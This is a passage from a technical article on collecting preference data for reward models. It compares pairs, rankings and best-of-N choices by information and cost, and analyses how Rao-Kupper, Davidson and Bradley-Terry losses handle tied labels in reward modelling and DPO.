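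The same doubt applies, less strongly, to ordinary lists. An annotator who likes long answers will tend to favor them across all 36 comparisons implied by a ranking of nine. Six separate pairs can go to six people, whose tastes partly cancel out, while three rankings can go to at most three people. A real ranking therefore probably contains less information than the calculated figure, and the gap depends on how much annotators' tastes differ.

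People also struggle to compare many items at once, which is why Zhu and colleagues treat K as a small number. They cite a 2003 recommendation by Saaty and Ozdemir to ask for preferences over no more than seven options. InstructGPT's labelers ranked up to nine. Katkuri and colleagues, who ranked images of a robot arm, suggest in their 2026 paper that pairs are popular with human annotators partly because people may struggle to give a full ranking when the differences among candidates are subtle.

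### What developers have collected

In *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019) trained OpenAI's first reward models for language. They asked people to pick the best of four responses, rather than compare two or rank all four, because with more options an annotator spreads the effort of understanding the prompt over more responses. They collected about 5,000 choices for continuing a story in a given style and 60,000 for summarisation.

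At equal scores, a choice of the best of four carries 1.5 units, less than half of what a full ranking of the same responses would give. But it takes only three comparisons instead of five, because the annotator keeps the better response at each step. In the summarisation example above, the annotator reads about 318 tokens per unit, fewer than with a pair but many more than with a full ranking.

Agreement on these choices was low. Ziegler and colleagues agreed with one another about 60% of the time, compared with 25% for random guessing. They agreed with the hired labelers 38% of the time on positive sentiment and 46% on summaries of Reddit posts. Careful annotators can also disagree often. If two annotators chose with exactly the probabilities implied by the running example's scores, they would pick the same response out of four only 38% of the time.

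InstructGPT switched from pairs to full rankings in 2022, but Meta used pairs for Llama 2. Its annotators wrote a prompt and then chose between two responses, generated by two versions of the model at different levels of randomness. Meta gathered more than 1.4 million of these comparisons. It said it chose pairs mainly to "maximize the diversity of collected prompts", but added that other schemes were worth considering.

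For a fixed amount of reading, pairs do cover twice as many prompts as rankings of four. But Meta's annotators also had to write each prompt, which adds to p, the fixed cost of a prompt, and makes pairs more expensive. Meta accepted a higher price per comparison in exchange for variety, and its report includes no experiment that tests whether this was worthwhile.

Later reports also mostly describe pairs. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) describes human comparisons of two responses, with a seven-point rating, for the model versions that handle images. *Beyond Pairwise* (2025) finds that most alignment methods still rely on pairs, even when richer feedback is available. Developers typically convert a ranking into all the pairs it implies, and academic studies often score several responses with a reward model and keep only the best and the worst.

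The amount of data leading developers now collect is harder to establish. *Decoding Alignment* (2025), a survey of what developers disclose, counts about 160,000 comparisons in the datasets Anthropic published in 2022 but finds no figures for the company's later models.

### Experiments at equal cost

Song, Yu and colleagues (2024) tested Meta's reasoning most directly, in *Scaling Data Diversity for Fine-Tuning Language Models in Human Alignment*. They fixed the total number of responses to label and varied how many belonged to each prompt, the same trade-off as in the budget of twelve responses. In the larger version of the experiment, 48,000 labelled responses made up 24,000 pairs, 16,000 rankings of three or 12,000 rankings of four.

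Policies were trained directly on these data by one of two methods, without training a separate reward model on them. Preference Ranking Optimization (PRO) uses a loss much like Plackett-Luce on the whole ranking, while supervised fine-tuning imitates only the top response. A reward model not used in training then scored the policies' responses.

| Method and model | 24,000 pairs | 16,000 rankings of three | 12,000 rankings of four |
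|---|---|---|---|
| PRO, OPT-1.3B | 53.8 | 54.7 | 55.3 |
| PRO, LLaMA-7B | 55.2 | 55.9 | 57.5 |
| Top response only, OPT-1.3B | 52.6 | 54.2 | 55.1 |
| Top response only, LLaMA-7B | 54.6 | 55.5 | 56.1 |

Longer lists on fewer prompts did better in every row, and comparisons judged by GPT-4 also favored them. With an eighth as much data, rankings of four still beat pairs, but rankings of three did not always.

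The experiment shows less clearly why longer rankings help. Moving from pairs to rankings of four raised the score by 1.5 and 2.3 points with PRO, and by 2.4 and 1.5 points with the method that ignores all but the top response. Most of the benefit could therefore come from having a better top response to imitate, since the best of four is usually better than the best of two. Song and colleagues explain the gains from imitation this way. A reward model doesn't imitate the top response, so it might gain much less.

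Song and colleagues took pairs from Anthropic's published data, added responses from two other models and used a reward model, not people, to rank them all. Fatigue therefore couldn't make the labels on long lists less reliable. These results support longer lists when labels are equally reliable at every length, which is the assumption most in doubt for human labelers.

*Annotation-Efficient Language Model Alignment via Diverse and Representative Response Texts* (2024) includes a similar comparison, but keeps only the best and worst response from each list. With the same total number of labelled responses, random pairs on every prompt produced policies that beat the starting model between 59.3% and 59.9% of the time, according to one of three reward models used as judges. Lists of four on half the prompts reached 60.3%, and lists of eight on a quarter reached 60.6%, but these gains are within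 the reported error of about one point. Lists of 128 on one sixty-fourth of the prompts reached only 51.6%, barely better than no preference training. Having so few prompts clearly hurt, though discarding 126 of the 128 responses must also have hurt.

The same study's own method made better use of extra responses by generating many per prompt, selecting two that were both varied and representative, and sending only those two to the annotator. At its best setting, it won 62.4% of the time according to the same judge, with every prompt still in the dataset. Generating responses costs little compared with paying people to read them, so careful selection can make pairs more informative without adding much to the cost.

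Long lists look less attractive when cost is counted in judgements instead of responses. *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation* (2024) measured cost as the number of pairwise comparisons in a simulated sort. It studied data for testing reward models, not training them, and examined how well accuracy on a test set predicts the quality of the resulting policy. For best-of-N sampling, more responses per prompt improved the prediction for the same number of comparisons, but the benefit faded quickly when that number was small. For policies trained with reinforcement learning, longer lists brought no significant advantage.

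In robotics, *Learning Reward Functions by Integrating Human Demonstrations and Preferences* (2019) compared full rankings with best-only choices in a driving simulation and a lunar landing game, with 25 questions each and three or five options per question. The algorithm learned the reward significantly faster from full rankings, and ranking three options worked as well as choosing the best of five. The equal-score calculation gives a similar result, with 2.3 units for a ranking of three and 1.6 for a best-of-five choice. The ranking also takes less work in this case, with three options to read instead of five and three comparisons to make instead of four.

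### When an AI model does the labelling

When the annotator is an AI model, the cost usually depends on the number of calls and the amount of text processed, and the model can rank a whole list in one call. In an example from *RewardAnything* (2025), comparing every pair of ten responses to one prompt takes 45 calls, while the paper's own model scores and ranks all ten in one. Comparing every pair also means processing each response nine times. Sorting them with pairwise comparisons would take about 22 calls, many of which would have to wait for earlier results.

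AI judges may favour whichever response comes first, so careful users run each comparison in both orders. *Think Before You Score* (2026), which concerns reward models for generated images, notes that this adds to the number of comparisons, which already grows with the square of the number of candidates. Comparing only some of the pairs reduces the work, but each candidate's reward then depends on which others it was compared with.

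Counting only model calls can make rankings look more efficient than they are. *Pairwise Comparison for Bias Identification and Quantification* (2025), a paper on detecting media bias, counts one call for comparing two texts and one for ranking a whole list. By that measure, ranking nine texts takes no more calls than comparing two and gives more than 12 times as much information. But the model has to process nine texts instead of two, so the advantage per token is closer to threefold when the prompt is short.

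The greater uncertainty is whether a model ranks long lists accurately. Katkuri and colleagues' robot experiment offers some evidence, because it gave every method the same number of questions. GPT-5.6 Luna answered four questions in each round of training, for a total of 728 calls per run. Each question was about a pair of images or a list of three, four or five images. The table shows how often the trained robot arm completed each task, averaged over five runs.

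| Label and loss | Open a drawer | Close a door | Press a button |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pairs | 89% | 39% | 38% |
| Rankings of three, split | 83% | 44% | 36% |
| Rankings of four, split | 84% | 52% | 45% |
| Rankings of five, split | 89% | 47% | 7% |
| Rankings of three, Plackett-Luce | 74% | 40% | 22% |
| Rankings of four, Plackett-Luce | 86% | 48% | 41% |
| Rankings of five, Plackett-Luce | 81% | 54% | 26% |

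A ranking of five carries 5.4 times as much information as a pair by the equal-score calculation, but the longer lists had no consistent advantage. On the drawer task, pairs did at least as well as every kind of ranking. That task left little room for improvement, since an arm trained on the true reward succeeded only 86% of the time. The other two tasks left plenty of room, with success rates of 100% and 88% when training on the true reward.

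The differences are too noisy to show that rankings failed. Standard errors ranged from 3 to 22 percentage points, and none of the paired tests between the two ranking losses was significant after correction for multiple comparisons. The largest difference, 26% versus 7% for rankings of five on the button task, had a p-value of 0.045 before correction and 0.405 after.

Katkuri and colleagues also tried asking for just one ranking of three images per round on the drawer task, which cut the number of calls from 728 to 182. Average success fell from 89% with four pairs per round to 49% with the Plackett-Luce loss and 55% with splitting. Individual runs with rankings ranged from complete failure to complete success. One ranking of three is worth about 2.3 pairs, so the calculation predicts a drop, but with five runs the difference between the Plackett-Luce version and pairs was not statistically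 significant (p = 0.093).

One possible reason for the weak results from long lists is that some of a model's mistakes aren't random. If it consistently misreads a certain camera angle, further comparisons repeat the mistake instead of averaging it out. The choice of model also mattered a great deal. In preliminary trials on another task, a smaller open model, Qwen3-VL-8B, produced no successful policies.

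## Probability models that allow a tie

Responses B and C in the running example have true scores of 1 and 0.8, and many annotators would rather call them a tie than choose one. The Bradley-Terry model gives a tie zero probability. Two extensions, from 1967 and 1970, give it a nonzero probability, so developers can train on ties as well as decisive comparisons. Both assume that people declare ties mainly when the scores are close.

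### What a tie can mean

That assumption suits some ties better than others. An annotator who declares a tie may mean that the responses are:

- equally good, such as two correct answers to an easy question. Close scores describe this case well.
- equally bad. Close scores fit if both are bad to the same degree, but "both are bad" often means only that neither is acceptable, and one unacceptable answer can be much worse than another.
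- different but balanced, as when one is more accurate and the other is clearer. Close scores fit if annotators weigh those merits alike.
- impossible for the annotator to tell apart. Close scores fit if the difference is too small to notice. They don't fit if the annotator can't follow either of two proofs, one of which is wrong.

Some sites where people vote on chatbots' answers separate "both are bad" from a tie. *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (2026) counts 18.7% of votes as ties and another 17.0% as "both are bad". It treats a "both are bad" vote as a sign that neither answer met the voter's own threshold. Such a vote depends on how good each answer is, not on the gap between them, so training on it as a tie could move the scores of a poor answer and a terrible one closer together.

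*Drawing Conclusions from Draws* (2025) questions whether a tied vote means that two chatbots are equally capable. Ties were more common on very easy queries (risk ratio 1.37) and on highly objective ones (1.35). This is a problem for ranking chatbots, since a strong model and a weak one can both answer an easy question. It matters less for reward models, which score responses, because two correct answers to an easy question should get similar scores.

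### The Rao-Kupper and Davidson models

P. V. Rao and Lawrence Kupper proposed their model in 1967. According to *Ranking in the generalized Bradley-Terry models when the strong connection condition fails* (2014), they meant it for cases where the items don't differ in quality or the judge can't perceive the difference. In their model, an annotator perceives the score gap g with some random error and reports a preference only if the perceived gap is larger than a threshold. A smaller perceived gap in either direction produces a tie, so a tie is the middle level of a scale of preference strength.

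Write the threshold as log θ, where θ is at least 1. The three probabilities are:

P(first preferred) = σ(g − log θ)

P(second preferred) = σ(−g − log θ)

P(tie) = (θ² − 1) · σ(g − log θ) · σ(−g − log θ)

Roger Davidson's 1970 model starts from a different requirement. The odds of preferring the first response to the second should stay at e^g, as in the Bradley-Terry model, even when ties are possible. Call e^score a response's strength. Davidson made the tie probability proportional to the geometric mean of the two strengths, multiplied by a parameter ν that controls how common ties are. Dividing everything by the second response's strength gives:

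P(first preferred) = e^g / Z

P(second preferred) = 1 / Z

P(tie) = ν · e^(g/2) / Z

where Z = e^g + 1 + ν · e^(g/2).

With θ = 2, the Rao-Kupper threshold is 0.693. If A is ahead of B by a gap of 1, A wins with probability σ(0.307) = 0.576, B wins with probability σ(−1.693) = 0.155, and they tie with the remaining probability of 0.269. For the same gap and ν = 0.75, Davidson's terms are 2.718 for A, 1 for B and 1.237 for a tie. Dividing each by their sum gives probabilities of 0.549 for A, 0.202 for B and 0.250 for a tie. The table shows the same calculation for other gaps, with probabilities in the order win, tie, loss.

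| Gap | Rao-Kupper, θ = 2 | Davidson, ν = 0.75 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.333, 0.333, 0.333 | 0.364, 0.273, 0.364 |
| 0.2 (B over C) | 0.379, 0.330, 0.291 | 0.400, 0.272, 0.328 |
| 1 (A over B) | 0.576, 0.269, 0.155 | 0.549, 0.250, 0.202 |
| 4 | 0.965, 0.026, 0.009 | 0.893, 0.091, 0.016 |

The Rao-Kupper model with θ = 1 and the Davidson model with ν = 0 don't allow ties, and both reduce to the Bradley-Terry model. The two differ most when the gap g is wide, because the tie probability shrinks in proportion to e^(−g) under Rao-Kupper but only e^(−g/2) under Davidson. At a gap of 4, a tie is more than three times as likely under Davidson with these parameters, so Davidson's model is less sensitive to a careless tie on a lopsided pair.

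The models also give different odds for comparisons that don't end in a tie. At a gap of 1, the odds of A over B in these comparisons are e^1 ≈ 2.72 under Davidson and 3.71 under Rao-Kupper, because the Rao-Kupper threshold turns many of the closest comparisons into ties. Whether ignoring ties biases the scores therefore depends on which model is right.

Davidson's model works as if the annotator first decided whether to declare a preference and then chose a winner by the ordinary Bradley-Terry rule. Arnaudo, Bennouna and Martin (2026), in *Interpretable Feature Discovery from Unstructured Data Using LLMs and Statistical Choice Models*, apply a closely related model to comparisons of documents by language models. The language model either mentions a feature on which two documents differ or does not, and it is more likely to mention the feature when the documents' scores on it are further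 apart. *Davidson-Luce model for multi-item choice with ties* (2019) extends Davidson's approach to choices among several items.

Neither model can distinguish near-copies from different responses that are equally good, because each model has only one tie parameter. Two versions of a poem that differ by a comma will almost always tie. With an excellent sonnet and an equally excellent limerick, most readers may have a favourite but disagree about which is better. Both pairs have a gap near 0, so the models predict the same share of ties for each.

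### How a tied label changes the scores

A tied label contributes minus the logarithm of the tie probability to the loss. Under Rao-Kupper this is

−log(θ² − 1) − log σ(g − log θ) − log σ(−g − log θ).

The first term doesn't depend on g. The second has slope −(1 − P(first preferred)) and the third has slope 1 − P(second preferred), so the total slope is

P(first preferred) − P(second preferred).

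Davidson's loss for a tie is log Z − g/2 − log ν. Its slope is P(first preferred) + P(tie)/2 − 1/2, and since the three probabilities add up to 1, this equals

(P(first preferred) − P(second preferred)) / 2.

Both slopes are positive when the first response has the higher score and negative when the second does. Gradient descent moves the gap against the slope, so a tied label pulls the gap towards 0 and has no effect if the scores are already equal.

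A half-and-half soft label has a similar effect. Its loss is the average of the Bradley-Terry losses for a win by each response, which has a slope of σ(g) − 1/2. Davidson's slope approaches this value as ν approaches 0. The Rao-Kupper slope approaches twice this value as θ approaches 1, because a tie then counts as a full win for each response instead of half a win.

| Label | Gap 0 | Gap 1 | Gap 4 |
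|---|---|---|---|
| Tie, half-and-half soft label | 0 | 0.23 | 0.48 |
| Tie, Davidson, ν = 0.75 | 0 | 0.17 | 0.44 |
| Tie, Rao-Kupper, θ = 2 | 0 | 0.42 | 0.96 |
| First preferred, Bradley-Terry | −0.50 | −0.27 | −0.02 |
| First preferred, Davidson, ν = 0.75 | −0.50 | −0.33 | −0.06 |
| First preferred, Rao-Kupper, θ = 2 | −0.67 | −0.42 | −0.04 |

Allowing ties also changes the effect of decisive labels on training. At a score gap of 1, both models push the winner's score up more strongly than Bradley-Terry does, because the annotator chose a winner when a tie was available. Under Rao-Kupper, the loss for a decisive comparison is the Bradley-Terry loss with a fixed margin of log θ.

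### Setting the tie parameter

The simplest way to choose θ or ν is to decide how often two equally good responses should tie. That probability is (θ − 1)/(θ + 1) under Rao-Kupper and ν/(ν + 2) under Davidson. In *On Extending Direct Preference Optimization to Accommodate Ties*, Chen, Yang and colleagues (2024) assumed a probability of one half, which gives θ = 3 and ν = 2. They write the Davidson value as ν = 1 because their formula has 2ν where the one above has ν.

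Several later projects use θ = 5, which gives equally good responses a two-thirds chance of tying. Liu, Ge and Zhu chose this value in *Reward Learning From Preference With Ties* (2024) because it gave the best accuracy among 1, 2, 5 and 10 in a related test with a very small language model. That test used a dataset without ties, so its result is little evidence of how often people declare ties.

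Fixing θ also affects the scale of the scores. The tie probability falls to 18.7%, the share of ties in the arena votes above, at a score gap of about 1.7 with θ = 2 and about 3.0 with θ = 5. A reward model trained with the larger value therefore has to spread its scores further to predict the same share of ties, and wider gaps have a stronger effect on the policy in reinforcement learning. A larger θ also weakens the effect of each tied label on the scores. At a gap of 1, the slope of the loss on a tied label falls from 0.42 with θ = 2 to 0.28 with θ = 5.

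Developers can learn the parameter along with the network's weights instead of guessing it, provided the data contain some ties. The loss must then include the term −log(θ² − 1). Code that uses a fixed θ can omit this term, but if θ is learned without it, minimising the remaining terms pushes θ to its lowest allowed value, whatever the labels are. In Davidson's model, the predicted tie probabilities at the best-fitting ν add up to the number of ties in the training data, which provides an easy check.

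### Adding ties to DPO

Chen and colleagues put both models into DPO, where the score gap measures how far the policy has shifted the odds between two responses from the reference model's odds. Training on a tie therefore pushes the policy's odds toward the reference model's. The researchers expected this to keep the policy closer to the reference model.

The researchers tested this on Chinese-to-English translation, French-to-English translation and summaries of Reddit posts. No large preference dataset with ties labeled by humans existed, so they generated ties automatically. For each sentence to translate, a model produced 32 translations, and BLEURT, an automatic quality metric, scored them against a human translation. The best and worst formed a clear pair, and the two different translations with the closest scores formed a tied pair. For summaries, the researchers trained a model with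 DPO on human choices and treated the pair with the smallest score gap for each prompt as a tie, which gave about 14,000 ties, or 15% of the pairs.

The table shows the highest-scoring run of each method for two of the tasks. Translation quality is the BLEURT score, and the summary column shows how often an automatic judge preferred the policy's summary to a human one. Plain DPO can't represent a tie, so each tied pair still needed a winner. This was the translation with the slightly higher BLEURT score, or the summary already marked as preferred in the dataset. The table leaves out one translation run whose long, repetitive output scored high.

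| Training | Translation quality | KL from reference | Summary win rate | KL from reference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 61.6 | 0 | 37.5% | 0 |
| DPO, clear pairs only | 67.1 | 29.0 | 71.5% | 57.1 |
| DPO, clear and tied pairs | 66.6 | 18.2 | 69.5% | 70.7 |
| Rao-Kupper, clear and tied pairs | 67.1 | 11.7 | 68.0% | 12.5 |
| Davidson, clear and tied pairs | 67.1 | 13.3 | 71.5% | 54.1 |

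For Chinese translation, both tie models matched the quality of DPO trained on clear pairs at less than half the distance from the reference model. In French, the best BLEURT scores of all four methods were within 0.2 points of each other. In summarisation, the tie models did better than plain DPO when the policy stayed close to the reference. At a KL divergence of about 10, Davidson's model won 67.2% of comparisons and DPO trained on clear pairs won 63.7%. With 256 test summaries, each rate has a standard error of about three points, so the difference could be due to chance.

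The score gaps give clearer evidence. On new Chinese translation pairs, plain DPO trained on clear pairs gave tied pairs an average gap of 0.7 with a standard deviation of 13.2. It scored one translation far above the other in most ties, but did not consistently favor the better or the worse one. Training with tied pairs and the Rao-Kupper loss brought the average to 0.0 and the standard deviation to 1.3. The average gap on clear pairs also shrank, from 8.2 to 2.9, but by much less than the spread on ties. Accuracy at classifying pairs as clear or tied rose from 60% to 73%.

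Chen and colleagues didn't test tied pairs with half-and-half labels, so their results don't show whether a full tie model is better than that simpler option. They checked whether the ties in the summary data were real by swapping the winner and loser in every tied pair. Plain DPO won 58.6% of comparisons before the swap and 60.9% after it, which suggests the original order carried little information.

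Guo, Yin and colleagues (2024), in *TODO*, also added the Rao-Kupper threshold to DPO. They took ties from UltraFeedback, a dataset in which GPT-4 scores each response, by counting equal scores as a tie. A popular version of that dataset has a winner marked even for pairs such as two nearly identical answers about the dancer Ninette de Valois, both scored 8.5. They trained Mistral-7B and Llama 3-8B on sets of 20,000 pairs, of which 0% to 30% were ties.

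The method predicted preferences better than DPO on similar data and on RewardBench. But it also beat DPO on datasets with no ties, where the threshold acts only as a fixed margin, so some of the improvement may come from the margin rather than the ties.

### Ties labelled by language models

Liu, Ge and Zhu wanted to train on ties declared by people but found such data scarce and expensive to collect. They instead used two language models, Llama3-70b and Qwen2-72b, to judge whether the two responses in each pair of Anthropic's published preference data were equally good. Of more than 160,000 pairs, Llama labelled 847 as ties and Qwen labelled 3,553.

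These shares, about 0.5% and 2%, are far below the 18.7% in the arena votes. The wording of the question may explain part of the difference, since a model asked whether two responses are "equally good" might answer no when both are equally bad. Language models also seem to declare few ties in general. In *Chatbot Arena Meets Nuggets* (2025), GPT-4.1 judged responses to single-turn arena queries and labelled only 4.25% of the comparisons as ties, even though the tie category included pairs of poor responses.

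With so few ties, training on the full dataset would hardly have changed the result. Liu, Ge and Zhu therefore built smaller datasets with different shares of ties. They trained two versions of Pythia-2.8B, a small language model, on each dataset, one with ordinary DPO and the other with DPO using the Rao-Kupper model. When one of the two large models had labelled the ties, the other judged the results. The Rao-Kupper version won more often as the share of ties rose, and won well over half the time when the dataset contained only ties.

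The result for ties alone doesn't show that a model learns anything useful from ties. DPO training starts with the policy equal to the reference model, so every gap is 0, and at a gap of 0 a tied label has no gradient. In principle, a policy trained only on ties never changes. The tie-aware version in that test was therefore the starting model, and ordinary DPO lost to it after training on winners chosen from near-equal pairs. This shows that forcing a winner onto such pairs can do harm. The datasets that mix ties with decisive comparisons are more informative. When Llama labelled the ties and Qwen judged, the tie-aware version won more than half the time at every tie share above 20%. It did slightly worse when the two models swapped roles, possibly because Qwen had labelled too many pairs as ties.

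The researchers also ran a simulation with a known true reward and labels drawn from the Rao-Kupper model. They trained one reward model with ties and another with a randomly chosen winner for each tied pair. The reward model trained with ties had a smaller average error in its score gaps, by 0.021 when θ was 2 and 0.035 when θ was 10. These differences are small, and the simulation favoured the Rao-Kupper loss because the labels came from the Rao-Kupper model.

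### Ties declared by people

People have long declared ties when voting on chatbots, and *A Statistical Framework for Ranking LLM-Based Chatbots* (2024) applies both tie models to these votes. Earlier rankings counted a tie as half a win for each side. These rankings give each chatbot one score and don't train a network to score new responses.

The most direct test for reward models comes from video generation. In *Improving Video Generation with Human Feedback*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025) hired professional annotators to compare 182,000 pairs of generated videos on visual quality, motion quality and how well they matched their prompts. Annotators could choose either video or declare a tie. The researchers trained one reward model with the Bradley-Terry loss and another with the Rao-Kupper loss (θ = 5).

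The evaluation measured accuracy on a separate set of human comparisons, once with ties and once without. When ties were included, a score gap below a cut-off counted as a tie, so the Bradley-Terry model could also predict ties. The cut-off was the one, out of many tried, that best sorted pairs into wins, losses and ties.

| Quality judged | Random scores, with ties | Bradley-Terry, with ties | Rao-Kupper, with ties | Bradley-Terry, without ties | Rao-Kupper, without ties |
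|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Visual quality | 47.4% | 52.3% | 60.5% | 77.1% | 76.3% |
| Motion quality | 59.1% | 59.4% | 64.6% | 73.5% | 72.4% |
| Match to prompt | 37.3% | 53.1% | 53.6% | 71.6% | 72.1% |
| Overall | 41.9% | 61.2% | 61.5% | 72.6% | 73.4% |

The Rao-Kupper model recognised ties much better than the Bradley-Terry model in visual and motion quality, and about equally well elsewhere. Neither model was consistently better on decisive comparisons. Random scores probably reach 59% on motion because that is roughly the share of ties, and a cut-off that calls every pair a tie labels all the tied pairs correctly. By this measure, the Bradley-Terry model learned almost nothing about which videos tied on motion.

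The experiment doesn't compare policies trained with the two reward models, so it can't show whether recognising ties leads to better videos. The printed formula also multiplies the wrong term by θ when the first video wins, which would cap the probability of that outcome at 0.2 for θ = 5. *Reward Lightning* (2026) later used the same loss, also with θ = 5, for faster video generation.

*SoliReward* (Lian, Zhong and colleagues, 2025) tested the effect on a policy, but with ties inferred from human judgements of single videos. Annotators marked each video as a pass or a fail on a given quality. The researchers treated two passes as a tie, with a half-and-half soft label, and a pass paired with a fail as a decisive comparison. They left out pairs of fails because two deformed figures may not be equally deformed.

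Adding the ties raised the reward model's accuracy only slightly, from 77.6% to 78.3%. But a video generator trained with its scores improved from 0.869 to 0.900 on an automatic measure of how realistic people look, and from 0.17 to 0.33 on a motion score. According to Lian and colleagues, the reward model without ties gave a few acceptable videos unusually high scores, and the generator learned to copy whatever features had produced those scores.

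## Dropping ties, splitting them or forcing a choice

Most reward models are trained with the ordinary Bradley-Terry loss, which has no place for a tie. Developers who keep that loss have four ways to treat tied pairs. They can:

- drop the tied pair;
- split it, by giving it a half-and-half soft label;
- pick a winner at random;
- use forced choice, so that annotators can't declare a tie at all.

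If annotators who see no difference guess at random, then splitting ties, picking a random winner and forcing a choice all have the same expected loss and differ only in noise. Dropping ties changes the expected loss, and whether it distorts the score gaps depends on why annotators declare ties.

### The same average with different noise

The loss for a half-and-half label is the average of the Bradley-Terry losses for a win by each response. Picking the winner at random with equal probability gives the same loss on average, and so does forcing a choice if the annotator in effect flips a coin. More generally, Liu, Pan and colleagues (2024) prove in *Reward Modeling with Ordinal Feedback* that two labelling schemes have the same expected loss if their average labels match for every pair.

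Individual training steps do differ. At a gap of 1, a half-and-half label always gives a slope of 0.23, while a random winner gives either −0.27 or 0.73. Those two values average 0.23, but each differs from it by 0.5.

Picking a random winner for each tie adds noise, so more comparisons are needed. Suppose two responses are nearly equal and a share t of their comparisons end in ties. A short variance calculation shows that random winners need 1/(1 − t) times as many comparisons as half-and-half labels to estimate the gap between the responses with the same precision. If a third of comparisons are ties, that is 1.5 times as many.

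Liu, Pan and colleagues ran an experiment that isolates this effect. They used a large reward model to estimate the probability that one response beats the other in each of a dataset's 80,000 pairs. They then drew two kinds of label with the same average. For a pair with a probability of 0.8, the better response won 80% of the time under the winner-only labels. Under the labels with ties, it won 60% of the time and tied the other 40%. The table gives the accuracy of small reward models trained on each kind of label, averaged over five runs.

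| Model | Labels | Held-out accuracy | RewardBench accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | Winner only | 93.3% | 76.7% |
| Llama 3.2 1B | With ties | 93.6% | 80.2% |
| Gemma 2 2B | Winner only | 93.7% | 82.4% |
| Gemma 2 2B | With ties | 93.8% | 85.8% |

Less noise raised the RewardBench score by about 3.5 points but made almost no difference on data like the training set. The simulation overstates the benefit of allowing ties, because its annotators never chose the worse response when they could declare a tie, whereas real annotators sometimes do.

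### The gap each treatment learns

More data reduces noise but does nothing about bias. Take A and B, whose true gap is 1, and the probabilities worked out earlier for Rao-Kupper with θ = 2 and Davidson with ν = 0.75. The Bradley-Terry loss fits the log odds of whatever labels remain, and splitting adds half of the tie probability to each side, so the learned gaps are:

- Rao-Kupper, dropping ties: log(0.576 / 0.155) = 1.31
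- Rao-Kupper, splitting ties: log(0.710 / 0.290) = 0.90
- Davidson, dropping ties: log(0.549 / 0.202) = 1.00
- Davidson, splitting ties: log(0.673 / 0.327) = 0.72

Random winners and random forced choices give the same gaps as splitting. The same calculation for other gaps gives:

| True gap | Rao-Kupper, drop | Rao-Kupper, split | Davidson, drop | Davidson, split |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.27 | 0.18 | 0.20 | 0.15 |
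| 1 | 1.31 | 0.90 | 1.00 | 0.72 |
| 4 | 4.67 | 3.78 | 4.00 | 2.72 |

Dropping ties gives the exact reward gap under the Davidson model but overestimates it under the Rao-Kupper model, because it removes the closest comparisons. The overestimate can grow to log θ, which is 0.69 here. Splitting ties underestimates the gap under both models, because it counts half of every tie as a vote for the worse response.

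So dropping ties preserves the size of the gap only if annotators who do choose follow the Bradley-Terry odds, as Davidson assumed. Liu, Pan and colleagues make a third assumption, that the average label equals the true preference probability when ties count as half. Splitting ties would then be exact, but neither tie model satisfies this assumption.

None of the treatments changes which response scores higher, and within each column the distortion is close to multiplying every gap by the same factor. Under the Rao-Kupper model, dropping ties multiplies small gaps by about 1.3 and a gap of 4 by 1.17. A developer who tunes the KL penalty by trial and error would compensate for most of this scaling.

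Rescaling the scores can't correct the distortion when some kinds of pair tie much more often than the models predict. Suppose 100 people compare two answers with the same content, one of them in bullet points. Ninety call it a tie, six prefer the bullets and four prefer plain text. Dropping the ties ignores the ninety people who said the formatting didn't matter, and gives a gap of log(6/4), or 0.41, twice the gap between B and C. Splitting the ties gives a gap of log(51/49), or 0.04.

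The reverse happens when people declare a tie because they can't judge. Say 30% of annotators can't follow either of two proofs, and the rest prefer A to B at the usual rate of 73%. Dropping the ties leaves the gap at 1, while splitting them shrinks it to 0.67. So it makes sense to split "equally good" ties and drop "can't tell" ties, but an interface with a single tie button records both the same way.

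In translation experiments, Chen and colleagues added tied pairs to plain DPO's training data, with the marginally better translation as the nominal winner. This cut the standard deviation of the reward gaps on new ties from 13.2 to 4.8. The share of those ties that a Rao-Kupper classifier recognised from the gaps rose from 33% to 62%, compared with 72% for training with the Rao-Kupper loss itself. A model trained with an ordinary loss can therefore learn that responses are close even from nearly arbitrary winners, though adding the ties lowered plain DPO's translation quality somewhat.

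### A bias formula for forced choices

Liu, Ge and Zhu worked out the bias for datasets whose annotators had no tie option. They assume that the Rao-Kupper model describes what annotators would have said if ties had been available. They also assume that an annotator who would have declared a tie picks each response with equal probability. The fitted gap ĝ is then related to the true gap g by

ĝ = g + log[(2θ + (1 + θ²)e^(−g)) / (1 + θ² + 2θe^(−g))].

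The added term always has the opposite sign to g, so forced choices make every gap look smaller. Its size never exceeds

log((1 + θ²) / (2θ)),

which is 0.22 for θ = 2 and 0.96 for θ = 5. At a true gap of 1, the fitted gap is 0.90 with θ = 2, as in the table above, and 0.58 with θ = 5.

To show that a bias of this size matters, Liu, Ge and Zhu cite a study of ten reward models trained on Anthropic's published preference data. For 83.6% of the pairs, the gap averaged across the models was between −0.6 and 2.94. But the bound is a worst case, and the bias is close to it only when the true gap is large.

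Their proposed correction takes the model's current gap as ĝ, solves the formula for g and puts that larger gap into the Bradley-Terry loss. As described, this seems to work in the wrong direction. With θ = 2 and a true gap of 1, A wins 71% of the forced choices, so the loss is lowest when the gap inside it is 0.90. If that gap is the enlarged one, the network's own gap has to be smaller still, about 0.80. Recovering a gap of 1 would require the opposite step, in which the loss shrinks the network's gap by the formula before comparing it with the labels. This amounts to using

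−log(P(first preferred) + ½ P(tie))

as the loss for a forced choice of the first response, with both probabilities from the Rao-Kupper model.

On Anthropic's data, the method still raised the accuracy of a 160-million-parameter Pythia model from 53.3% with ordinary DPO to 60.4% with θ = 5. A 2.8-billion-parameter version beat ordinary DPO in 55.8% of decided comparisons according to one AI judge and 53.7% according to another. Neither result shows that the sizes of the gaps became more accurate, because accuracy depends only on the sign of a gap and win rates depend on the quality of responses.

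### Guesses, faint preferences and habits

The discussion of forced choice so far assumes that annotators guess at random when they would otherwise call a tie. The reasoning behind the Rao-Kupper model gives grounds to doubt that assumption. An annotator whose perceived gap falls below the threshold still has a slight preference, and can follow it when forced to choose. If annotators do this, A would win 58% of the would-be ties at a true gap of 1 and θ = 2. All the choices together would follow the Bradley-Terry model exactly, so the fitted gap would equal the true gap. Forced choice would then work better than either dropping or splitting ties.

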